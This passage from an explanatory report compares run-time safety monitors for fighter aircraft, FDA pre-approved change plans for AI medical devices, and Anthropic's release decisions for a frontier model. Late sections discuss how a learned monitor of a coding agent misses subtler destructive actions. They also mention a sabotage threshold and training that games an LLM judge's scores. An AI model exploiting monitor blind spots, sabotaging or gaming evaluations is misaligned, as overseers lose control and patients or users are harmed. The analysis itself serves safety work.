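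ASTM published a standard for using it in unmanned aircraft in 2017. The current edition, F3269-21, is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It sets out these parts, and uses ground collision avoidance as an example:

| Part | Its job | In the F-16 | Fully assured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Normally controls the aircraft | The pilot | No |
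| Input manager | Checks incoming data for errors | Checks on navigation and other data | Yes |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is about to leave its limits | Compares the predicted recovery path with the terrain | Yes |
| Switch | Passes on commands from exactly one source | Gives control to the autopilot, then returns it | Yes |
| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft within its limits | Rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g | Yes |

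The pilot counts as unassured despite having a licence, because even a good pilot may occasionally be disoriented or unconscious.

Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain that the four trusted parts need the same development assurance level the untrusted function would need on its own. If an autopilot's errors could be catastrophic, the trusted parts must reach level A, but the autopilot need not. This saves work only if the trusted parts are much easier to verify than the function they supervise. Engineers can thoroughly examine a roll and a pull-up, but nobody knows how to examine Daedalean's runway network as thoroughly.

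### When to pull up

Auto GCAS waits until almost the last moment to start a recovery. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a 2009 NASA presentation by Skoog, shows how it chooses that moment. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now, including a delay, the roll, the 5-g pull and the climb. It compares this path with the highest stored terrain in each stretch of ground ahead, and starts the recovery when the two are about to meet.

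A simplified version needs only three numbers. Suppose an aircraft with its wings level is descending at 100 metres a second. It takes half a second to respond and then accelerates upwards at 40 m/s². (In a shallow dive, a 5-g pull leaves about 4 g after gravity, or 39 m/s².) It loses 50 metres during the delay and another 125 while the pull-up stops the descent. With $v$ for the rate of descent, $t_d$ for the delay and $a$ for the upward acceleration, the height needed is

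$$v\,t_d+\frac{v^2}{2a}=100\times 0.5+\frac{100^2}{2\times 40}=50+125=175\text{ m}$$

The recovery must begin at least 175 metres above the ground, plus a margin for errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction. The second term depends on the square of the speed, so at 200 metres a second the aircraft would need 600 metres.

Too large a margin would interrupt pilots who were in full control. In a 1995 study described by Hobbs and colleagues, pilots dived towards the ground and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

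At 100 metres a second, an aircraft covers 150 metres in 1.5 seconds, so the recovery should begin between 175 and 325 metres above the ground. Every allowance for error has to fit within that band. Skoog prefers to measure the margin in time because a fixed distance that is ample in a slow descent can be far too small in a fast one.

### Staying inside the safe set

At 150 metres, the aircraft in this example has not hit anything, but it can no longer avoid doing so. Engineers therefore define a safe set, which contains only the states from which the aircraft can still stay within its limits. They describe the set with a function $h(x)$ of the aircraft's state $x$, which here consists of its height $z$ and rate of descent $v$. The aircraft is in the safe set when $h(x)\ge 0$. For the dive,

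$$h(x)=z-v\,t_d-\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 200 metres, $h$ is 25, so the aircraft has 25 metres to spare. At 150 metres, it is −25.

A control barrier function is an $h$ for which some available command can always keep the aircraft in the safe set. The usual condition on the command is

$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)\,u\bigr)\ \ge\ -\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)$$

- $u$ is the command, such as how hard to pull up.
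- $f(x)$ is how the state would change without a command, and $g(x)$ is how strongly the command affects it.
- $\nabla h(x)$ is how much $h$ changes when each part of the state changes. The whole left side is therefore the rate at which $h$ rises or falls.
- $\alpha$ is a function that the engineers choose. It is zero when $h$ is zero and grows as $h$ grows.

The condition lets $h$ fall quickly while the aircraft has plenty of room, more slowly as the room runs out, and not at all once $h$ reaches zero. To see this in the dive, ignore the delay and let $u$ be the upward acceleration. If $\alpha$ allows $h$ to fall by at most its own value each second, the condition becomes

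$$u\ge a\left(1-\frac{h}{v}\right)$$

An aircraft still descending at 100 metres a second would need no pull-up at 225 metres, at least 20 m/s² at 175 metres, and the full 40 m/s² at 125 metres. The intervention can therefore increase gradually, whereas Auto GCAS switches directly from the pilot's control to a fixed manoeuvre.

The guarantee depends on the model's numbers being accurate. If the aircraft could slow its descent at only 30 m/s², stopping would take 167 metres instead of 125, and an aircraft that began its recovery at the calculated height would hit the ground.

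### Do no harm first

Skoog lists the priorities of Auto GCAS's designers, in order, as doing no harm, not impeding the pilot, and preventing collisions. To avoid doing harm, the system takes control only when this is reasonably certain not to make matters worse. It does nothing if equipment it relies on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the avoidance manoeuvre.

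Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or select a mode with smaller safety margins for low-level flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that ranking collision avoidance last among the system's priorities was critical to getting it accepted. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

A hypothetical example supports the designers' order of priorities. Suppose a cautious system could prevent every crash into the ground, but gave so many false alarms that pilots switched it off on one flight in ten. It would prevent about 90 per cent of crashes. A system that missed 2 per cent of crashes but stayed on would prevent 98 per cent.

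The designers had a lot of evidence before the system entered service. Skoog counts more than 2,500 automatic recoveries and over 40 evaluation pilots during 22 years of work on an experimental F-16. The system saved that aircraft from a crash in 1995. In later tests, crews aimed at a mountain peak and began with at least four seconds to spare. They planned to reduce this margin in steps to 1.5 seconds, and to stop earlier if they reached the limit of their comfort. After those tests, according to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers adjusted the path predictions and altitude buffers to protect pilots in more situations and reduce unnecessary activations.

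Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) gives the same total and notes that the system contains no machine learning. These saves are unusually direct evidence that a safety system works, although some of the pilots might have recovered at the last instant without it.

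The failures are harder to assess. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths in which a pilot flies a working F-16 into the ground. Neither that page nor Lockheed Martin's gives, alongside the saves, a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent or of the times it pulled up for no reason. Outsiders would need the first count to check the 98 per cent figure, and the count of needless pull-ups to tell whether the designers met their second priority.

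### AI agents in the cockpit

The X-62A is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 at the US Air Force Test Pilot School in California. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, has used it to test whether machine-learning agents can fly a fighter. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the agents' first flights, in December 2022.

By September 2023, the team had flown 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That is an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The agents then fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

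If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles per hour, they were just over a second apart. Safety pilots were on board to take over, but a second left them almost no time to notice a mistake and react. On the closest passes, protection must have come mainly from limits the teams had set beforehand.

The Air Force has published some information about how often the safety pilots stepped in. AviationPros' *Air Force Aircraft Incorporates Machine Learning To Test Cutting-Edge Capabilities* reports that when Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A in 2024, neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls during the dogfight tests. A flight carrying the Secretary may not have been typical. The rate of interventions across all flights, with the reason for each intervention, would be much better evidence.

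In September 2024, the aircraft carried Guardrails, a monitor that uses control barrier functions. For Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, a human pilot deliberately tried to break its limits in 14 tests over five flights. Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, and takes the smallest margin along that path as $h$. It then blends the pilot's command with the command for the turn:

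$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{turn}},\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta\max(0,h)}$$

$\lambda$ is close to zero far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and reaches one at the limit, where Guardrails has full control. The constant $\beta$ determines how abruptly control passes between the pilot and Guardrails. Blending avoids calculating $\nabla h$, which would be slow for a detailed model of an aircraft.

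Guardrails kept the aircraft within its altitude limits and behind a virtual fence even when the pilot steered hard towards them. However, g-forces exceeded the 4-g limit by fractions of a g because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the model's. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes, but under ASTM's definitions any breach of a predefined bound is a failure of the run-time assurance system. Setting the limit on commands slightly below 4 g would probably have prevented these breaches.

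Guardrails also intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against a limit. A stronger takeover would have reduced the bobbing but left the pilot with less control. One test ended when the pilot took over from Guardrails.

The programme expanded in 2026. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents used an infrared sensor to make 27 autonomous intercepts of other aircraft in eight flights. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) describes two test programmes in which the aircraft followed AI commands within limits set by the user. In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a person supervising.

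*Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that by October the Air Force had more than 30 proposals for X-62A flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028. The aircraft, which still carries safety pilots, had also flown its first agent from an outside developer.

### Approving the limits instead of every update

An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory attributes the speed of the X-62A's testing to its "safety trip system". The team can fly an agent, update it with data from the flight and fly the new version within hours, without airworthiness or safety problems. The change process in EASA's draft rules would probably be much slower.

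If the trusted parts keep the aircraft within its limits whatever commands they receive, the safety argument does not depend on the untrusted controller. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. ASTM lists easier upgrades after certification among the aims of the 2021 edition of its standard. An FAA software specialist contributed one of the standard's examples, an autopilot that keeps learning in flight, with the human pilot as a second fallback. EASA's draft would not allow such a system.

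Changes to the trusted parts still need full approval, and so do changes that take the aircraft into conditions for which engineers have not verified the recovery. Applied to some possible changes, the reasoning gives these results:

| Change | What needs fresh approval |
|---|---|
| Retrained agent, with the same task and limits | Only whether it now triggers more recoveries |
| Lower altitude floor | The new limit and the monitor's trigger point |
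| Flight at lower speeds | Whether the recovery still works there |
| New terrain data | The data that the monitor uses |

Boeing's extension of MCAS in 2016 would have belonged with the altitude floor, because it relaxed a limit.

The first row matters because no recovery function is perfect. Suppose a recovery fails once in 10,000 attempts. If the old agent triggers one every 1,000 flight hours, the aircraft breaks its limits once in 10 million hours, which is acceptable for a hazardous failure. If the new agent triggers one every 10 hours, the aircraft breaks its limits once in 100,000 hours, which is acceptable only for a major failure. The aircraft now breaks its limits a hundred times as often, even though the trusted parts are unchanged. ASTM therefore advises designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor complex function. A sensible change process would test each new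 agent in simulation and reject it if it triggered recoveries more often than an agreed rate.

The X-62A is encouraging evidence for this approach, but it is a research aircraft with a safety pilot on board, and the Air Force can accept risks that a civil authority would not. The 100,000 lines of changes also don't show how much work the envelope saved, because the total doesn't separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them.

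### Limits that nobody wrote

A monitor enforces only the limits that someone has written, and only if its sensors can detect when the aircraft is approaching one. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a stored terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. If a new mast is missing from the database, the system will not stop a pilot from flying into it. Avoiding other aircraft requires a separate system.

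The Guardrails tests revealed another risk that was missing from the list, like the hazard from the Nimrod's overflow valve. The engineers had set limits on height, position and g-force but left airspeed out of the equations because Guardrails did not control it. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly while staying within every limit. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

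A monitor can sometimes catch an error without identifying its cause. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration in which engineers at Collins Aerospace trained a neural network only on pictures taken in the morning to steer an aircraft along a runway, then tested it in the afternoon. Separate monitors estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline using GPS, ordinary image processing and motion sensors, and slowed or stopped the aircraft when it was about to stray too far. Because they tracked the aircraft's position, they did not have to detect that the afternoon light was unfamiliar, which is the harder task Daedalean gave its uncertainty monitor.

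### When there is nowhere safe to go

Under ASTM's standard, an aircraft may use the untrusted function only in conditions where a monitor can detect trouble and a verified recovery is available. If $D_M$ is the set of conditions that the monitors cover and $D_{RF}$ the set that the recovery functions cover, the permitted set is their overlap:

$$D_{RTA}=D_M\cap D_{RF}$$

However good the monitor is, the permitted conditions can therefore include only those in which some recovery works. In Cofer's demonstration, the aircraft could stop, although this causes a problem if another aircraft needs the runway. An aeroplane in flight can't stop, so it needs a fallback such as climbing or circling in clear air. When an F-16 is too slow to pull up, Auto GCAS can only warn the pilot.

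Recoveries can also conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and cross into forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, even if that means crossing the boundary. A single system that handles both dangers together might avoid them with a climbing turn, but such a system costs more and takes longer to develop. With the modular design, someone has to decide beforehand which limit the aircraft should break.

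### When the monitor is a learned model

Under ASTM's standard, developers who use a language model as a classifier to monitor a coding agent would have to assure the classifier as thoroughly as they would otherwise have had to assure the agent. If they could do that, they might not need a monitor. Cofer raises the same difficulty when he asks whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. Engineers can do this for a dive because the danger depends on a few measurable quantities, but they have no equation for whether a user meant to authorise a deletion.

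Some limits on a software agent are as simple as an altitude floor. For a spending cap, $h(x)$ is the money that would remain after the proposed payment, and a few lines of ordinary code can refuse any payment that would make $h(x)$ negative. Code can also block network access or protect a folder. These limits apply to any agent, so a developer can replace the agent without verifying the limits again.

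A learned monitor doesn't have this advantage, because developers measure its catch rate on the actions of particular agents. Suppose a classifier catches 95 per cent of plainly destructive commands but only 30 per cent of deletions that go slightly beyond what the user wanted. If nine in ten of the old agent's dangerous actions are plainly destructive, the classifier catches 88.5 per cent of them. A more capable agent might rarely issue plainly destructive commands, so that nine in ten of its dangerous actions are the subtler kind. The same classifier would catch only 36.5 per cent of those actions overall. The new agent may still be safer if it makes far fewer mistakes, but the developer can only find out by testing the two together after every update.

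A software agent has an easier fallback than an aircraft because it can usually stop and wait. There are exceptions, such as a half-finished database transfer, and stopping can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

Learned models may be more useful for proposing a fallback than for deciding when to use one. Hobbs and colleagues describe aircraft systems in which an unverified controller, possibly a neural network, generates an escape route. A trusted monitor simulates the route and accepts it only if it stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe. If the route fails, the aircraft can still follow the last one that passed. Similarly, before a coding agent changed a database, a model could write a procedure for undoing the change. Ordinary code would then run the change and the undo procedure on a copy, and let the agent proceed only if the copy ended up identical to the original.

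## Changes approved in advance for AI medical devices

A trusted monitor can keep an aircraft above a minimum altitude whichever controller is flying it, so engineers can replace the controller fairly freely. No simple program can intervene in the same way when a network that reads lung scans misses a disease, because the network's report looks just like a correct one. So anyone who updates the network has to show again that it works.

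A learned system usually improves when its developer retrains it on more data. If regulators required a new approval for every retrained version, improvements would reach patients slowly or not at all, but if they never required one, a manufacturer could win approval for one network and sell another. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this the "update problem" and traces it to rules designed for products that stay the same, such as pharmaceuticals.

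The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to AI medical devices in advance through predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer applying for approval describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section covers medical devices in general. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for devices that use AI. The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025, and a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) describes the same decision flowchart and six worked examples. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised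 plan may be selling an illegal product, which the FDA can seek to seize.

### What goes into a plan

A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether people or software will install the change, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The FDA recommends a small number of specific changes.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system, test it and release it. It includes the acceptance criteria. The test data must be separate from the training data and should generally come from different sites.
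- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Every change must keep the device within its intended use. The guidance illustrates the boundary with invented devices, including these four:

| Device | Change its plan allows | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Retraining that cuts false alarms and keeps sensitivity within an agreed margin | Claiming that the retrained model can also predict a crisis before it begins |
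| Skin-lesion software for doctors | Running on smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Using a heat-sensing camera, or selling a version to patients |
| Ventilator adviser | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |
| Feeding-tube checker | Retraining that finds more misplaced tubes | Finding collapsed lungs in the same X-rays |

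The manufacturer in the monitor example needs a new submission, even though nothing has got worse, because it never agreed with the FDA how to test predictions. The ventilator example is stricter, because a manufacturer that could change the reference standard after retraining could choose one that its model happened to pass.

### An update to a lung-scan reader

Fibresolve, made by Imvaria, analyses CT scans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a scarring of the lungs that is hard to tell apart from more than 200 related diseases. It reports either "Suggestive of IPF" or "Inconclusive", and specialists weigh the result alongside other evidence. Imvaria applied for FDA authorisation in June 2022 and received it in 2024.

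In November 2025, the FDA cleared a plan for changing Fibresolve (FDA, 2025). The review took just over four months, according to the FDA's public database, so a company that needed a similar review for every version could not retrain monthly. The plan allows Imvaria to change the model's architecture, add training data, and add inputs such as age, sex and lung function while keeping the CT scan as an input. The plan does not cover using Fibresolve to diagnose a different disease.

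*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update made under the plan. Version 2 adds a second network that uses age, sex and the amount of air a patient can forcibly breathe out. If any of these is missing, the system uses version 1. The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

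| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with IPF flagged, out of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Other patients wrongly flagged, out of 217 | 29 | 26 |

The improvement is small enough to be chance, as Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge. But the plan required only that version 2 be "non-inferior", which meant showing with reasonable confidence that it was not worse by 10 percentage points or more. Its sensitivity, the share of IPF patients it flagged, was 3.6 points higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher. The bottom of that range is well inside the margin, so version 2 passed. It also passed on specificity, the share of other patients it correctly left unflagged.

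### What would have blocked it

Suppose instead that version 2 had missed $k$ of the IPF patients version 1 found, and had found no new ones. With $n=83$ patients, the lower confidence limit on the change in sensitivity is roughly

$$-\frac{k}{n}-1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{k}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)}$$

With four missed patients, the limit is −8.7 points and the update passes. A fifth lowers the limit to −10.3 points, so the update fails and Imvaria could not have installed it under the plan.

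On this test alone, a version that found 30 patients instead of 34 could replace version 1. If the company then compared the next version only with that replacement, the next version could miss several more. To guard against this gradual decline, the FDA asks manufacturers to compare each update with the original device as well as the latest version.

Fixed thresholds give further protection. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also tested whether sensitivity exceeded 30 per cent and specificity exceeded 80 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent significance level, a version would have to flag at least 33 of the 83 patients to pass the sensitivity test. This is much stricter than the 10-point margin because it allows the number of patients flagged to fall by only one.

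### The original doubts remain

The 300 patients' scans date from 2005 to 2018. The FDA warned in *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve*, the record of its original decision, that results might not apply to modern scanners. It saw only a "small probable benefit" and required Imvaria to study the device on modern scans after release.

The FDA also disagreed with the original study's targets. Imvaria had compared Fibresolve's sensitivity with that of a panel of five experts, but its specificity with a fixed value of 80 per cent. Following strict diagnostic guidelines, the experts found only 13 per cent of the IPF patients and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the others, a specificity of 96 per cent. Fibresolve could therefore meet both targets by matching the experts' low sensitivity, even if its specificity was well below theirs.

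Version 2 passed its test on the same old scans, so the result can't settle the doubt about modern scanners. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues accept that this was not a new external validation, but argue that a fixed set of known cases is far more efficient than a new clinical study for every revision. That is reasonable for comparing two versions, because differences between patients affect both equally. But if Imvaria keeps reusing these patients, it may gradually choose designs that suit them. Daedalean's validation pictures could not serve as a final test of its runway network for the same reason. The FDA asks manufacturers how newer data will supplement or replace older data. In response, a manufacturer's plan could require fresh scans for every second or third update.

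### What outsiders can see

Most AI devices have no plan for changes approved in advance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent) had one, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that more than 1,247 AI devices had been authorised by mid-2025.

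The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the performance each change must reach, without revealing trade secrets. Fibresolve's summary lists the three kinds of change and states that performance will be at least non-inferior, but its overview of the plan doesn't give the margin. The 10-point margin appeared in July 2026, in a paper co-written by Imvaria's chief executive that also reported the results judged against it.

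The paper states that the plan fixed the margin in advance. This is probably true, since the FDA has the plan and could check, but readers have to trust the company. The paper also dates the plan to the device's original authorisation, whereas the FDA's letter says the agency reviewed and cleared it in 2025. Publishing the margin when the FDA clears a plan would remove the doubt and reveal little about how the network works.

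Summaries often leave out patient demographics too. Only 77 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had a summary that reported sex, race or ethnicity. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the tests included the groups that a retrained version might serve badly.

### A decision out of sight

A plan can leave an important decision to the manufacturer, which runs the test, judges the result and releases the update without the FDA having to see the result first. Even when the manufacturer later applies for something else, the FDA does not intend to re-examine whether changes made under the plan were adequate.

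Defenders can reply that a plan forces the manufacturer to set its acceptance criteria before it knows the results. Without one, a company can retrain its model, see the scores and then argue that they are good enough. A regulator can also challenge a 10-point margin more easily before a finished product depends on it. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from a surgeons' society, says that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could delay useful improvements.

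The reply is convincing if the criteria are specific and failing them stops the change. The FDA tells manufacturers to record a failure they cannot resolve and not to install the update. But if they trace the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan, they may test again. Retesting is reasonable if, for example, a file was corrupted, but repeated attempts weaken the test. If an unacceptable model has a 5 per cent chance of passing a single test, it has a 14 per cent chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. A plan should limit the number of retests and require the manufacturer to report them all.

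The criteria matter even more when nobody reviews an update before release. The FDA will consider plans for devices that retrain and update themselves, and it suggests limiting how far those updates can go. EASA's draft rules forbid certified aircraft systems from updating themselves this way in operation.

Manufacturers may also use a language model to judge which update is best. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance sets no standard of accuracy for such a judge, and proposes an independent clinical evaluation of any update the judge selects. Much of the evidence about these judges is preliminary, but the proposal is sensible because training can raise an update's score from the judge without helping patients. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI.

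### Monitoring after release

The FDA expects manufacturers to keep monitoring safety and performance as they make changes. It asks how they will detect problems in particular patient groups and whether they have a plan for reverting to an earlier version. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) objects that the guidance does not specify how to measure safety over time. The paper proposes ongoing limits on measures such as calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual outcomes) and closer review of devices near a limit.

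Measuring performance can be slow even with a good metric. In the Fibresolve study group, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days, so it would take about seven months to learn whether the device had been right about a typical patient.

A hospital could watch for a sudden change in how many scans the device flags without waiting for final diagnoses, but this check can miss a change in which patients are flagged. Versions 1 and 2 each flagged 63 of the 300 patients, even though they disagreed about ten of them. The test before release matters more because feedback is slow.

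### Planned changes in Europe and in aviation

The EU's AI Act similarly exempts some changes planned in advance from a new conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. A new assessment is required after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial.

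*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) finds that the American and European approaches have much in common, although the United States leaves the decision to a specialist agency for each sector. Other countries may follow. An international forum of device regulators finalised principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) in August 2026, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

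American aviation rules, by contrast, sort changes into minor and major by their effect on airworthiness, however long ago the manufacturer planned them.

| Rules | What brings a change back for approval | A planned retraining that noticeably alters performance |
|---|---|---|
| FDA | It could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or greatly changes the intended use, and no plan covers it | Goes ahead if it follows the plan and passes the tests |
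| EU AI Act | It was not planned, and it affects compliance or alters the purpose | Is not substantial if the system learns in use and the original assessment covered the change |
| American aviation | It has an appreciable effect on airworthiness | Is probably major, so the manufacturer must show compliance again |

The FDA's plans therefore apply to the kind of change that gets closer review in aviation. That caution makes sense where one error could kill hundreds of people. Specialists who use Fibresolve can disregard its answer, so a bad update is less likely to cause harm before someone notices.

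The manufacturer usually makes the first judgement about which category a change belongs in. A plan with numerical limits makes that judgement easier to check. When Boeing raised the limit on MCAS from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, it argued that the hazard had not become more severe. If an authorised plan had capped the movement at 0.6 degrees, the FAA could have sent the change back for review without first settling that argument.

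## Approving a frontier AI model before release

Imvaria can retrain its lung-scan reader without asking the FDA each time, but only within limits the FDA has approved. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, Anthropic set the limits itself, ran much of the testing and made the final decision.

Mythos 5.2 is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems available. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells the same model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access. With the release, Anthropic published a system card, a long document describing the tests and their results. Every three to six months it also publishes a risk report, which assesses the overall risk from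 its models and whether their benefits justify it.

### Thresholds in words

The closest thing to a certification basis is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.0, February 2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. It names four levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. The table summarizes these levels.

| Threshold | What an AI system at this level could do | Anthropic's judgement |
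|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | Reached by earlier models |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | Significantly help expert-backed teams to cause far more damage than COVID-19 did | Not reached by Mythos 5.2 |
| Sabotage | Use its access inside important organisations to make a later catastrophe more likely | Risk from Mythos 5.2 is "low" |
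| Automated research | Compress two years of AI progress into one | Not reached by Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic wrote that it could not yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety instead. An aircraft manufacturer must also make an argument, but it agrees on the acceptance criteria with the FAA before the main testing starts.

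### Two judgement calls

The biology decision shows why the criteria matter. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card on an exercise in which people used the model on difficult scientific tasks. One task concerned bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were.

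The time saved had nearly doubled, but the plans were still mostly unworkable. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, which seems reasonable, because a plan that won't work is of little use however quickly someone can write it. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher score would have changed it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 partly answers this by referring to weaknesses that the company had considered "disqualifying" for CB-2 in the previous model. A later model that overcame them would be harder to approve without close scrutiny, though someone would still have to judge whether it had.

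The decision on automated research was much closer. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company was more hesitant in a private version, where it called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

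METR also spent 11 weeks on its own assessment. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR put the speed-up at a factor of roughly two, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8, which supports Anthropic's decision. At the top of the range, that factor would be well over two.

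The measurements are inconclusive, so the answer depends on which conclusion has to be proved. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design complies, so uncertainty counts against approval. Anthropic's February threshold applies once the company determines that a model could double the pace, so the safeguards will probably stay as they are if the company is unsure. Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate in objecting to the decision on whether Mythos 5.2 met this threshold.

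Even a finding that the model had crossed the threshold would not automatically have stopped the release. Anthropic's plan for that case includes ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development and an externally reviewed risk report. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry but doesn't commit to meeting it alone.

### What outsiders could check

METR tested Mythos 5.2 without payment before its release. METR (2026) found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the published text. METR's observations date from 23 September, nearly seven weeks before the release, and concern a version it calls "Model 3 Early". An aircraft manufacturer would have had to show that the tested version matched the approved design.

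METR saw far more evidence for the 11-week assessment, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

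In aviation too, most test reports stay between the manufacturer and the authority. But the FAA can refuse a certificate, while METR can only publish its disagreement. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, but no release depended on METR being satisfied.

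### A commitment that Anthropic could withdraw

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did, which could have meant pausing development. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for every developer, and commits to those recommendations only where it can be confident that relevant competitors are following them too.

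Anthropic argued that one careful company can't control the total risk. If that company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

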